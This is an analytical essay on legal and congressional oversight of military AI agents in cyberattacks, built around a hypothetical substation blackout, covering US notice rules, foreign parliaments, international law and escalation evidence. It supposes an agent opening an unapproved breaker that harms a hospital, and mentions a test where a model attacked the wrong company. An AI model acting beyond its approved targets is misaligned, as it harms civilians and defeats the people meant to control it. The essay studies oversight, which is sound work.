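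The president must normally report the finding to the House and Senate intelligence committees before the action begins. In extraordinary circumstances the president may tell only eight people: the leaders of both parties in each chamber and the senior members of both parties on each intelligence committee. The president can also withhold notice until afterwards, but must then inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay.

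This is stricter than the military rule because the president has to approve the action personally and Congress is normally told beforehand. Neither requirement gives Congress a veto, but members who object can tell the president before the action begins.

Covert action law does not apply to "traditional military activities", and section 394 puts clandestine military cyber operations in that category. It defines them broadly, as operations that the president or the secretary has authorised, that the government intends to keep secret, and that serve a military purpose, such as a plan approved in anticipation of hostilities. An AI agent could therefore open the same circuit breakers under covert action law or under the military rules, depending on which organisation sent it. A government that wanted to avoid telling Congress beforehand would have a reason to give the job to Cyber Command.

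### The substation attack against the clock

Suppose Cyber Command's agent starts at noon on a Monday, in peacetime, and opens the breakers at six in the evening. The hospital's generator fails, and a patient dies before the power returns at eight.

| Rule | Latest notice | Who hears |
|---|---|---|
| War Powers Resolution, if the attack counts as hostilities | Wednesday evening | The leadership of both chambers |
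| Section 395 | Wednesday evening, or 48 hours after the operation ends | Defence committees |
| Section 396, if the agent counts as a reviewed weapon | Wednesday evening | Defence committees |
| Section 394 | The next quarterly briefing, possibly more than three months later | Defence committees |
| Covert action law, if the CIA sent the agent instead | Normally before Monday's attack, but the president can delay it | Intelligence committees, or eight leaders |

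Every one of these notices can lawfully arrive after the patient has died. If the adversary retaliated on Tuesday, most members of Congress would learn of the American attack from the retaliation. If somebody leaks a sensitive operation, the secretary must ensure as far as practicable that the defence committees are notified immediately, but by then the public may know too.

Section 395 doesn't specify what a notice must contain. One sentence about a successful operation against a military power supply might satisfy it, even if it didn't mention the hospital or that an AI agent chose the breakers. The Pentagon's own procedures may require more. Waxman proposed in 2020 that Congress ask to be told about some kinds of collateral damage as well as operations and targets. The current definition of a sensitive operation, which Congress rewrote in January 2021, partly meets this proposal because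 it covers operations that turn out to have medium or high collateral effects.

Congress could require notice before any planned attack on civilian infrastructure. The main objections are that more people would know the secret and that some targets disappear quickly. The covert action rules already address both by letting the president tell only eight members of Congress or, if necessary, tell them later. A planned blackout will usually allow a few days for notice, so the requirement would cause few problems. But the notice would be of little use unless the committees also learned how much the AI agent could decide on its own.

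### Whether an agent's many actions are one operation

The 48-hour rule was easier to apply when an operation involved a few people attacking a few machines. An AI agent might attack 50 substations over three weeks, choosing each target based on what it learned from the previous one. None of the notice rules define where one operation ends and another begins.

If the 50 attacks count as one operation, the 48-hour deadline arguably starts after the last attack, and the committees could receive a single notice 23 days after the first blackout. If each attack counts as a separate operation, the first notice is due within 48 hours of the first attack. But planners might then rate each attack as low-risk and send no notice at all, even though the attacks together blacked out a region.

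During clashes with Iran in the Persian Gulf in 1987 and 1988, the Reagan administration treated the incidents as separate, so the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit never stopped the operation. Officials could make the same argument about an AI agent that causes a short blackout every few days. Each blackout would be over within hours, so they could claim that no hostilities were continuing.

It would be better to start the deadline for notifying Congress at the agent's first physical effect, and require another notice when it moves on to a new facility or country, than to count every action separately. Most of an agent's actions only move it through a network or collect information, and committees would learn nothing from thousands of notices about passwords. Planners should also have to assess the combined risk of the agent's actions, as they would when requesting the president's approval.

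### The 17-month wait for NSPM-13

Notices are also less useful to members who don't know the rules officials are supposed to follow. Congress waited a long time to see NSPM-13, President Trump's 2018 memorandum on approving military cyber operations. MeriTalk reported in 2020 that Representative Jim Langevin, a Rhode Island Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, complained that the administration took more than 17 months to provide the documents Congress needed to oversee those operations.

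Both parties pressed for the memorandum. In February 2019, the committee's Democratic chairman and its senior Republican signed a letter asking the president for it, as did the leaders of the subcommittee responsible for cyber operations. When months passed without an answer, Congress used the annual defence bill, which Trump signed that December, to require that the memorandum be handed over. The same law required the secretary to send the defence committees, by 1 March, a written summary of every named military cyber operation of the previous year.

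Section 395 was already in force during the wait, so the defence committees could have been told that an operation had happened without being able to check whether the right person had approved it.

After reading the memorandum, Langevin said he was more confident that the necessary checks existed. He still wanted to know whether the operations worked, not just how many there had been. For AI agents, members would also need to know how often an agent did something its handler had neither ordered nor expected.

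### Money, and the defence bill for 2027

Congress can also refuse to fund an operation, as it did in 1973 when it ended American bombing in Cambodia by cutting off the money from 15 August. This works because a war needs steady spending on fuel, bombs and pay. An AI agent is much cheaper to run once built. The fastest successful run on AISI's best-defended test network cost about $50, which is too little for a budget committee to notice.

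To limit agents through spending, Congress therefore has to forbid a use, not just provide less money. It writes such bans regularly. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill of June 2026, for example, would bar the Pentagon from spending money to remove the Army's stored equipment from Europe. A similar clause could bar it from funding any agent that sends commands to civilian power equipment without a person's approval.

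That draft was an early version of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027. The act sets policy and authorises spending, while separate appropriations acts provide the money. The House passed its own version on 22 July, and the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee released a negotiated text on 8 December. As of 9 December the bill was not yet law, and negotiators may have changed or dropped any of the June proposals on AI and contractors.

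The negotiated bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has a section on autonomy requirements for unmanned surface vessels and another on a trial of automated tools for protecting the data in AI systems. Neither section covers who must approve a cyberattack.

#### Human control

The Senate committee's draft would write the Pentagon's review process for autonomous weapons into law and give "appropriate levels of human judgment" more specific content. According to the Arms Control Association, a system would have to:

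- let human operators supervise it and intervene or shut it down
- have a fail-safe that allows manual control
- give its controllers adequate monitoring data
- keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets

The Pentagon would also have to keep a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Its weapons testing office would check that systems work under realistic conditions against an adversary that adapts, but the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut that office's funding by two thirds.

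These rules would help in the substation case. If the agent opened breaker 12 because it couldn't reach breaker 7, the records should show that. The first three requirements would be hard to meet on an air-gapped network, because the handler could neither watch the agent nor take over. But the draft doesn't require a person to approve each attack, so a handler who only watched for 40 seconds might satisfy it.

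It is also unclear how far the rules would apply to cyber operations. A law that copied the exclusions in the Pentagon's existing directive would not cover the agent. The Senate Armed Services Committee describes the provision as covering "autonomous weapon systems and AI capabilities", which could be broad enough to include it. A sentence in the law's definitions stating whether such agents are covered would settle the question.

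The committee wanted more AI agents and more control over them. Its draft calls for a department-wide system for using agents "at scale and speed" and security standards for them. The Arms Control Association reports that the draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI.

#### Contractors

The June draft would also let Cyber Command test paying private companies to break into foreign networks. Contractors can currently supply the tools, but only uniformed personnel may do the "hands-on-keyboard" work, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Contractors at the Keyboard?* (2026). Supporters hope civilian hackers will help the United States against China, which has far more cyber operators, as Breaking Defense's *SASC advances provision to allow contractor cyber operations* (2026) explains.

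The trial would be narrower than the president's August programme against foreign criminals. Contractors could gain and keep access to networks under the authority of Cyber Command's commander, with military or civilian Pentagon staff directly overseeing them. The committee's summary does not mention letting them cause damage. The August programme allows disruptive attacks, and the president created it without a new law. An interviewee in Defense One (2026) called that programme privateering but acknowledged that Congress, not the president, grants letters of marque, the licences that once let private ships attack an enemy.

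In the substation case, a contractor could run the agent for six hours and then hand it over to a soldier for the last 40 seconds. This division is fairly easy to enforce with human hackers, because the contractor's staff can stop work at the handover. But an agent that can find the breakers can usually open them too, so enforcing the division would depend on software that blocks commands to the equipment until the handover.

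Congress might hear little about the contractor's part. Section 395 covers operations intended to have a cyber effect, and gaining access may not count as such an effect. If the contractor's agent accidentally tripped a breaker and cut power to the hospital, the Pentagon could argue that the 48-hour rule did not apply because nobody had intended any effect. Congress could prevent this by requiring notice of any physical damage or loss of power, even if unintended.

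## What other parliaments and international law require

Congress usually learns of an American cyberattack after it happens. If another country had sent the agent into the power network, different people would have had to approve the operation before the breakers opened.

| Country | Who must agree beforehand | The legislature's part |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A commander, the secretary or the president | Mostly notice afterwards |
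| Britain | Ministers | No legal veto, but a committee can ask questions later |
| Germany | The government, and parliament if the attack counts as an armed deployment | A veto, except in urgent cases |
| China | Probably the top military leadership, though the rules are secret | None that is publicly known |

### Britain

The National Cyber Force has carried out Britain's offensive cyber operations since 2020. It combines staff from the Ministry of Defence, the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and the foreign intelligence service SIS (MI6). The fullest public account of its rules is its *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice* (2023). Ministers approve its operations, and the foreign secretary and the defence secretary are jointly accountable for them.

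According to King's College London's *The ethics of offensive cyber*, senior British ministers authorise cyber operations below the level of armed conflict under the Intelligence Services Act 1994 and the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. Ministers must find the operation necessary and proportionate. Under the 2016 act, a judge must normally approve a minister's warrant before it takes effect. The 1994 act, which seems the better fit for cutting off electricity to a foreign base, does not require a judge's approval for acts abroad.

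A British request for the substation attack would therefore go to a minister, but it isn't clear how much detail the minister would have to approve. The National Cyber Force says that an operation passes through several approval stages and that everyone involved knows who signs off at each one, but it doesn't publish who that is. A minister might approve a campaign against the base and leave the choice of breakers to an officer, or to the agent.

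The force plans its operations to be accountable (legal and ethical), precise in timing and target, and calibrated, meaning that planners assess the likely effects, including escalation, and reassess them when circumstances change. It also promises to use capabilities that are predictable and controllable. An AI agent that opens breaker 12 because it can't reach breaker 7 would have trouble meeting that standard. But these are statements of policy, and the document doesn't mention AI.

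Outside scrutiny of the UK's National Cyber Force comes mostly after an operation. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner reviews how the force uses its statutory powers, and a tribunal hears complaints. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee also oversees the force and can question ministers about an attack that affects, for example, a hospital, but it has no power to stop the attack.

Parliament as a whole has no legal veto over conventional war either. RUSI's *'Unconventional Practices'* explains that the power to wage war is still a royal prerogative, which ministers use in practice. After the Iraq war a convention developed that the House of Commons should have a say before British forces go into combat, but governments have not always followed it. The Institute for Government's *Parliamentary approval for military action* gives two exceptions, a deployment to Mali in 2013 and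 strikes on Syrian chemical weapons sites in 2018. After the Syrian strikes the prime minister made a statement to the Commons, but there was no vote.

Attempts to strengthen the convention have failed so far. In 2019 a Commons committee proposed a resolution setting out when members expected the government to consult them, but nothing happened, according to the Hansard Society's *Does Parliament decide on war*. A more recent UK private member's bill, the *Military Action (Parliamentary Approval) (No. 2) Bill*, would require approval for deploying "armed forces and military equipment for armed conflict". Bills of this kind rarely become law. Even if this one passed, it might not cover a handler who stays in Lancashire, where the National Cyber Force has its headquarters, and sends only code abroad.

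In November 2026 Sky News asked General Sir Rob Magowan, head of Britain's Cyber and Specialist Operations Command, whether the force was conducting offensive operations. He replied "Absolutely", according to Newsweek's *The secret cyber attack war is coming into the open* (2026). He named Russia, China, Iran and North Korea as threats and said they should expect consequences for their own cyber operations. Newsweek presents the four as Britain's targets, a slightly stronger claim than its quotations support. Magowan declined to identify any operation, in line with the force's general rule of not acknowledging them.

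Such general admissions don't help Parliament judge a particular attack. RUSI's *Licence to Operate* (2026) argues for more openness about how Britain conducts offensive operations, though not for disclosing each one. The government could publish how far ministers let a machine choose targets and still keep the targets themselves secret.

### Germany

Germany's rule is much stricter. In 1994 its Constitutional Court ruled that the government needs the consent of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, before deploying armed forces, with only narrow exceptions. According to *Für eine Stärkung des Parlamentsbeteiligungsgesetzes*, by a commission at the Hamburg peace research institute IFSH, the court placed this requirement in the untouchable core of the constitution in 2009. The Bundestag's research service says consent is necessary even to help a NATO ally that has been attacked, although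 refusing it would then be politically very difficult.

Under Germany's Parliamentary Participation Act, the government needs parliament's consent if soldiers of the Bundeswehr, the German armed forces, "are involved in armed operations" or can expect to be. According to Lawfare, when combat is planned in advance, the government must get a mandate before the Bundeswehr's cyber command operates abroad.

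It is harder to say whether the substation attack is an "armed operation", because nobody fires a weapon and the handler may never leave Germany. A government could also argue that no soldiers are involved if the agent carries out the attack, much as an American president might under the War Powers Resolution.

But the purpose of the rule is to give parliament a say before the country gets into a fight, and blacking out a military base could start one. In 2008 the Constitutional Court ruled that the government should have asked for parliament's consent before German crews flew in NATO surveillance aircraft over Turkey shortly before the Iraq war and in its first weeks. The crews watched radar screens and fired nothing, but they could have been drawn into the fighting. A handler who directs an attack on a base seems more involved than they were.

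The exception for urgent missions could matter more than the definition. The Bundeswehr's *Mission and tasks* explains that prior consent isn't required when the armed forces have to act quickly and, if necessary, in secret. In a 2015 case about an evacuation from Libya, the Constitutional Court ruled that the government need not seek approval at all for an urgent mission that is already over. The agent can carry out an attack in one afternoon, so almost any cyberattack would be over before the Bundestag could vote. But a planned attack is rarely urgent, even if the agent carries it out quickly.

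Secrecy is a more serious obstacle. If the Bundestag debated the substation in public, the adversary would learn which network to search. The Bundestag could perhaps approve a wider conflict and let the armed forces decide on individual attacks, but then it would not have voted on the risk to the hospital.

German officials have claimed fairly wide powers to respond to an attack. According to C4ISRNET, a military technology news site, Peter Tauber, then a junior defence minister, argued that striking back at an attacker's computers needed no new legal authority. Officials added that this applied only to counterstrikes.

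The consent rule applies to the armed forces but not to the intelligence services. Digital Watch's *Germany drafts reforms expanding offensive cyber powers* describes two draft laws, one letting the foreign intelligence service conduct cyber operations outside Germany and the other giving the security services more power to counter attacks. Some of the changes might need a two-thirds majority in both chambers. The government has approved a draft that widens federal authorities' cyber defence powers, but it still needed a vote in parliament when Digital Watch's *Germany approves draft law expanding cyber defense powers for federal authorities* was published. If an intelligence service gains the power to disable foreign machinery, the Bundestag would vote on the law but might never vote on an individual attack. The United States has the reverse problem, because its rules are stricter for operations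 run through the intelligence route.

### China

China doesn't publish its rules for approving cyberattacks. The armed forces answer to the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. In 2024 China dissolved the branch that had handled cyber operations and created a separate Cyberspace Force directly under the commission. This structure suggests that a military cyberattack on a foreign power grid would probably need approval at or near the top. The constitution gives the National People's Congress, the legislature, the power to decide on war and peace, but there is no public sign that it is involved in individual cyber operations.

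The Ministry of State Security, a civilian intelligence agency, also runs cyber operations and uses private contractors, so there may be more than one chain of approval. It's also unclear who approved Volt Typhoon, a hacking campaign that the United States and its closest intelligence allies attribute to China. They assessed that it was preparing for later disruptive or destructive attacks, according to RUSI. China's computer virus agency blamed the United States. Outsiders can't tell whether approval to enter the networks the hackers entered included approval to damage them.

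### When a blackout becomes a use of force

A vote in the Bundestag or a minister's signature makes an attack lawful under domestic law, but not necessarily under international law. The UN Charter bans the use of force but allows a state to defend itself by force if it suffers an "armed attack". The Charter doesn't define "use of force" or "armed attack".

In a 1986 case about American support for rebels in Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice treated armed attacks as the gravest uses of force and distinguished them from lesser ones by their "scale and effects". Lawyers have since applied this test to cyberattacks. Bothe, a German professor of international law, told the Bundestag that a cyberattack can breach the ban on force, or amount to an armed attack, if its scale and effects are comparable to those of armed force. The comparison depends largely on how much damage the cyberattack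 does.

The experts who wrote the Tallinn Manual, an influential but unofficial guide to how international law applies in cyberspace, suggested further factors. They include how directly and quickly the harm follows and whether the operation has a military character. Applied to different versions of the substation case, the test might give these results:

| What the attack does | Use of force? | Armed attack? |
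|---|---|---|
| Cuts power for two hours, and the hospital's generator starts | Doubtful | Very unlikely |
| Cuts power for two hours, and a patient dies | Arguable | Doubtful |
| Disables the protective relays, and a transformer burns out | Probably | Arguable |
| Blacks out 50 substations for a week, and many people die | Almost certainly | Probably |

Other lawyers might fill in the table differently. King's College London notes that the law is unclear on when an offensive cyber operation becomes a use of force. The United States has long held that any unlawful use of force can justify self-defence, so American lawyers would largely treat the last two columns as one.

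The classification affects how the target country may lawfully respond. After an armed attack, it may use force, as far as that is necessary and proportionate. After something less, it may generally take only countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts, short of force, that aim to make the attacker stop. Even the two-hour blackout probably violates the target country's sovereignty. The classification also affects who in Washington may approve an attack, because a use of force is one of the "Critical Outcomes" that the two directors of the August 2026 programme may not authorise.

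In October 2026, hackers manipulated the defrosting controls of refrigerators and freezers at more than 700 French shops in one night, ruining food and causing fires in at least 15 locations, Newsweek reports. French authorities put the damage at tens of millions of euros and blamed a unit affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Iran denied the accusation. If agents had started the same fires by hand, many lawyers would call it a use of force. The French foreign ministry condemned the operation, but Newsweek mentions no claim that it was an armed attack. A government may prefer not to classify such an operation, because calling it an armed attack raises expectations of a military response.

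### Choosing breakers under the law of armed conflict

During an armed conflict, a second body of law governs how each side may attack, regardless of which side started it. Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty. The United States never ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law, which binds states even if they have not joined the treaty.

The rule of distinction allows the attacker to aim only at military objectives, which include the base but not the hospital. The substation also serves civilians, but it can become a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and putting it out of service gives a definite advantage. Under the rule of proportionality, the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. There is no formula for this. A small chance of one death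 might be acceptable if the blackout stops a missile launch, but not if it causes only a minor inconvenience to the base.

The duty of precaution requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and to choose means that reduce civilian harm. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. If several targets would give a similar advantage, they must pick the one that puts civilians in the least danger. So if breakers 4 and 7 would cut power to the base just as effectively as breaker 12, with less danger to civilians, the agent may not choose breaker 12 merely because it is easier to reach.

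Some of these rules apply only to an "attack", which the protocol defines as an act of violence. Most of the Tallinn experts thought that disabling equipment counted as damage if repairing it required replacing physical parts. If a cyber operation causes a blackout by opening breakers, engineers can restore power by closing them. On the experts' view, such a blackout might not be an attack if planners don't expect it to injure anyone, and the rules of proportionality and precautions in attack would then not apply.

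A more general duty would still apply. The protocol requires "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations, and Jensen applies this to autonomous cyber operations in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (International Law Studies, 2020). The Tallinn experts, who included Jensen, a law professor, say everyone involved must keep track of the situation throughout a cyber operation, not just while preparing it. A handler can't do that once the agent is inside an air-gapped network. Jensen says the operators must then make sure that the agent itself can exercise constant care. Today's agents might not be able to do so.

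Article 36 of the protocol also requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This review covers the weapon in general and doesn't replace the judgement about a particular target.

A review at the time of purchase isn't enough for an AI agent, because a model update, a new tool or a differently worded goal can change how it behaves. Reviewers would have to decide which changes require a new review, test the agent in networks it hasn't seen, and set limits on its use, since an agent that is lawful against a closed military network may be unlawful in a civilian grid.

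### Why the state answers for its agent

A state can't escape responsibility by blaming its AI. Under rules that the UN's International Law Commission drafted in 2001, which courts widely treat as customary law, a state is responsible for what its armed forces and other organs do, even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. An AI agent is something an organ uses, not an organ or a person itself. Cyber Command's decision to launch an agent is therefore an act of the United States, and what the agent does after launch is part of the result of that act.

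If a private company runs the agent, the state is responsible for what the company does on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. A contractor with written government approval for an operation would usually meet that test. The state's responsibility is less clear if the agent then goes far beyond the approval, because the state could argue that it never directed that part.

Which rules the state broke is a separate question from whether it is responsible for the blackout. Opening the wrong breaker may violate the other country's sovereignty regardless of what anyone believed at the time. But whether the attackers took feasible precautions depends partly on what they could have known. If they skipped a check with an engineer because they trusted the AI agent, the mistake is much harder to excuse.

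A state also has duties regarding agents it didn't launch. Bothe describes a duty of due diligence, under which states must take appropriate care to prevent activity on their territory from harming other countries. A neutral country could be in breach if it knew that criminals or another government's agent were attacking the grid through servers on its territory and took no reasonable steps to stop the attack.

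The law would hold a state responsible for the agent only if someone could prove which state it was, and that is the harder problem. Csernatoni and Pawlak describe Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. About 17,000 people controlled its 1.5 million agents, an average of nearly ninety each, and it was difficult to trace who was accountable for what. An investigator at the substation could face the same difficulty.

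Individual punishment is even less certain. War crimes generally require intent or something close to it, and a handler who neither chose breaker 12 nor knew of the hospital may have had neither. Other people could be liable, such as a commander who deployed the agent knowing it was unreliable.

### Whether the law already requires a human decision

Some campaigners and governments argue that the law of armed conflict already forbids leaving an attack to a machine. Jensen disagrees. The law prescribes an analysis of the target, the expected harm and the precautions, and Jensen thinks the right question is whether an attack complies with it, not how much human control a weapon needs. In Jensen's view, a machine that did the analysis at least as well as a person would satisfy the rules. Jensen would replace the standard of the best application "humanly possible" with the "best application possible".

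Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's top lawyer, took a similar position in 2019, arguing that human control can be a useful means of protecting civilians but "is not, and should not be, an end in itself". Another scholar whom Jensen quotes, Masahiro Kurosaki, regards the law's focus on human decisions as a product of its history.

The International Committee of the Red Cross interprets the same rules in the opposite way. It says the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks must make judgements specific to the situation, and AI systems must be designed and used to allow this. It explicitly applies this view to cyber weapons. Greece and Germany also think the law requires some human control over selecting and engaging targets. Britain prefers to look at safeguards across the whole life of a weapon, and has argued that direct human involvement in every detailed action may be neither practical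 nor desirable.

The protocol's wording partly supports each side. Its precautions bind "those who plan or decide upon an attack". At the negotiations in the 1970s, Switzerland and several other countries complained that this phrase could burden junior officers with decisions that belonged to their superiors. The delegates were plainly thinking of people, but they were arguing about rank and didn't write a rule that a person must approve each shot. Jensen concludes that the phrase covers everyone involved in the decision, including those who order an autonomous weapon into battle.

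That seems right, and it weakens the objection that an autonomous weapon leaves nobody accountable. It also means that judgements made during planning count. The scholar Merel Ekelhof gives the example of a fighter pilot sent to bomb a position, who relies on an earlier review by a targeting team that includes a lawyer. In the substation case, an official who approves breakers 4 and 7 after an engineer has checked them has made the judgement the law requires, even if nobody is watching when the breakers open.

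The dispute is about the agent's choice of breaker 12, which nobody reviewed. The ICRC's view is that the agent may not make that choice because no person has weighed it, while Jensen would allow it if the agent can carry out the analysis properly. The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian doubts that it can, because words such as "excessive" are deliberately vague. The vagueness leaves room for context and lets a commander defend a judgement later, but a machine needs precise examples of right and wrong answers to learn from.

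Jensen's argument also offers only limited support for using present AI agents. Jensen writes that machines may be able to do this analysis "in the future", and leaves out systems that can think for themselves, which might include agents that reason their way to a target. An agent that attacks the wrong company because of a shared name, as Claude Opus 4.7 did in Anthropic's test, would fail a standard based on results. So the claim that the law already requires a person to approve every attack is too strong, but that doesn't mean the law lets a state use an agent that can't reliably tell what it is attacking.

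### The Geneva talks

Governments could settle the question with a new treaty. On 21 November 2026, states meeting in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to start work on rules for lethal autonomous weapons. The chair, Julien Thöni, said they would draft an international instrument over the next two years, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026).

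The countries didn't agree that an accord would be binding. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so one country can block an agreement. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Brazil, Austria and five other states had proposed opening negotiations on a rulebook but settled for a promise to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The UN's disarmament chief called this a significant achievement, while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate".

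The resulting rules might not cover the agent in the substation case. The experts' draft of December 2025 describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention. The description doesn't mention code. An agent that picks a breaker and opens it fits the part about selecting and engaging a target. But a government could object that the agent is only software and includes no weapon, and that opening breakers isn't "lethal" in the ordinary sense. It could also argue that a convention on conventional weapons is the wrong place to regulate hacking.

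If the rules did cover the agent, the draft's "context-appropriate human judgement and control" might still allow approval in advance, as long as the approved targets and limits were specific enough. Some governments want a much narrower definition of the weapons covered. In a 2018 paper for the talks, China listed among their basic features that they cannot be stopped once started. By that definition, an agent with a working stop command would be outside the rules, even if the handler had only 40 seconds to use it.

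## Whether cyberattacks and AI advice lead to escalation

The rules on who must approve a cyberattack matter most if such an attack can start or widen a war. Cyberattacks have rarely done so. But people ordered nearly all of them, and few caused physical damage, so the record is weaker evidence about whether an AI agent operating inside a power grid could start or widen a war.

An attack on the substation could escalate a conflict by three routes.

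| Route | How it might happen | What the handler could do |
|---|---|---|
| A leader chooses it | The adversary's president sees the base go dark and orders missile strikes in return | Nothing, once the breakers are open |
| The effect is larger than intended | The agent opens breaker 12, and a whole district loses power | Refuse the command, or stop the agent before it acts |
| The other side misreads it | The adversary finds the agent in the fifth hour and takes spying for the start of a war | Keep the agent away from the most alarming systems |

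A handler is most useful for preventing effects that are larger than intended, because these mistakes happen inside the operation and the handler may see them coming. A handler can't stop an adversary's leaders from retaliating, and has no authority to overrule a president who orders 50 blackouts instead of one.

Misreading is harder to prevent because the opponent makes the mistake. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, describes three ways in which a nuclear-armed state could wrongly conclude that its nuclear forces were under attack. It could mistake spying for an attack. Malicious code could spread by accident from ordinary military computers to nuclear ones. Or the state could blame its opponent for something a third country did. Acton adds that a state that fears losing its weapons has a reason to use them early. If the base in the substation case also runs a missile-warning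 radar, the blackout could look like preparation for a nuclear strike, and the handler may not know the radar is there.

### Surveys and crisis games

The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested whether people react to the damage an attack does or to the weapon used. According to Schneider's slides, published by the research company NSI (2018), American participants each read one of nine scenarios about an attack on a US power plant. The scenarios combined three means of attack (cyber, conventional and nuclear) with different effects, including economic loss and deaths. Kreps and Schneider found that people were less willing to retaliate with force after a cyberattack, even when the harm was the same.

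The target makes the study unusually relevant to the substation case. But its respondents were members of the American public who read a short text, whereas foreign officials would decide how to respond to the substation attack, some of them generals whose base had just lost power.

The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018), a post on a political science blog, reports similar restraint in a crisis game. Players acting as Chinese leaders tended to gather intelligence and lobby diplomatically rather than launch offensive cyber operations. In a survey of 800 people recruited online, about 52 percent chose to de-escalate, 30 percent chose a minor diplomatic or economic escalation and 18 percent preferred escalatory offensive options. These results are less reassuring about a government than about a population, because a government's decision may rest with one person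 who prefers the offensive options.

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes a larger game, in which 580 players worked through a crisis involving nuclear weapons. Some teams had a way to hack the enemy's nuclear command system, and some learned that their own was vulnerable. Fear of being hacked did not push teams into using nuclear weapons first. The researchers were more worried about teams that had a hacking tool, because confidence in it encouraged them to attack the enemy's nuclear forces more aggressively. Vulnerable teams were drawn to giving launch authority to subordinates in advance, or to automating it. A cyber threat could therefore lead a government to remove people from launch decisions, which makes a later accident more dangerous.

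Schneider's slides also note that war games had produced no evidence that cyber operations work as signals, partly because players had trouble connecting an action with its effect. If a president blacks out the base for two hours as a warning, the adversary may blame a faulty relay. Retaliation would then be unlikely, but the adversary would also miss the warning.

### What states have done after real attacks

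The political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen examined roughly 270 known cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016. They concluded that attacks generally neither provoked nor deterred further attacks. *Deescalation Pathways and Disruptive Technology*, a book chapter that reviews this research, reports that digital conflict typically does not lead to escalation and has not caused the death and destruction that early forecasters expected.

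A cyberattack may be unlikely to start a war for two reasons. According to an article in War on the Rocks, it is hard to identify an attacker quickly and confidently enough to retaliate, and cyberattacks usually destroy less than bombs, so a victim can absorb one more easily. Their low cost also makes them easier to launch, according to the same article. A state may therefore face more of them, even if each one is unlikely to start a war.

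One exception came in May 2019, when Israel stopped what it described as an attempted cyberattack and then bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas hackers. The two sides were already exchanging rockets and air strikes that weekend, so the hacking probably influenced the choice of target more than the decision to fight.

The American response to Iran in June 2019 is the best-known case of a government using a cyberattack in place of bombs. On 20 June Iran shot down an American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump approved strikes on radar and missile sites, then called them off shortly before they were due. He said afterwards that he did so after learning the strikes might kill about 150 people, which he considered disproportionate. According to press reports, Cyber Command went ahead with attacks on Iranian military computer systems, including a database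 Iran used to plan attacks on oil tankers.

No one has publicly tied any armed Iranian response to the cyberattack. Iran would probably have found 150 deaths much harder to ignore, so having a cyber option made the crisis less violent if the alternative was a strike that deadly. But if Trump would otherwise have done nothing, the cyberattack was an extra hostile act that happened to go unanswered. It also affected data and computers, not a power supply. The wider dispute continued, and in September the United States blamed Iran for an attack on Saudi oil facilities.

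### Cyber operations in the 2026 war with Iran

The United States and Israel used cyber operations to help start a war with Iran in 2026. The bombing began on 28 February. General Caine of the Joint Chiefs of Staff said two days later that space and cyber operations had disrupted Iran's communications and sensors. According to Financial Times reporting summarised in *The Four Hour Cyber War on Iran* (Uren, 2026), Israel had spent years getting into Tehran's traffic cameras and mobile phone networks, and used them to confirm that Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, was meeting senior officials at his compound. A cyber operation then disrupted phones nearby so that his guards could not receive a warning, and an air strike killed him.

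About four hours into the attack, Iran shut down the internet nationwide. CSIS's *How Will Cyber Warfare Shape the U.S.-Israel Conflict with Iran?* puts connectivity at 4 percent of normal, mostly because of government restrictions, though bomb damage to cables may have contributed. Uren suggests that this limits how useful cyber operations can be in wartime, because the better they work, the more reason the victim has to disconnect. RUSI's *Fog, Proxies and Uncertainty* reports that Caine described "continuous layering" of effects over the first 57 hours, so some cyber operations evidently continued.

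A shutdown like Iran's could also prevent an attacker's AI agents from receiving their handlers' stop commands just when the war was changing fastest.

These operations are poor evidence on whether a cyberattack alone provokes retaliation, because Iran was being bombed at the same time. The bombing gave it a much stronger reason to retaliate than the disruption of a phone network.

Iran's later cyber activity is more informative. In late July 2026 hackers attacked more than 30 municipal water systems in Minnesota, and American intelligence agencies judged that Iran was probably responsible, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026). Within days, at least 12 states had reported cyberattacks on water systems (CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems*). The FBI and the Environmental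 Protection Agency said the intruders had changed passwords and network addresses on equipment controllers and disrupted operations, which risked letting untreated groundwater into the pipes (ASIS International's *OT Cybersecurity Experts Call for More Controls, Grants*).

In Braham, a Minnesota city of about 1,800 people, the attack affected a pump at the treatment plant. Crews isolated the system and had the plant running again in about 90 minutes, according to *America's Water Systems Are Under Attack. We Are Not Ready* (Noyes, 2026).

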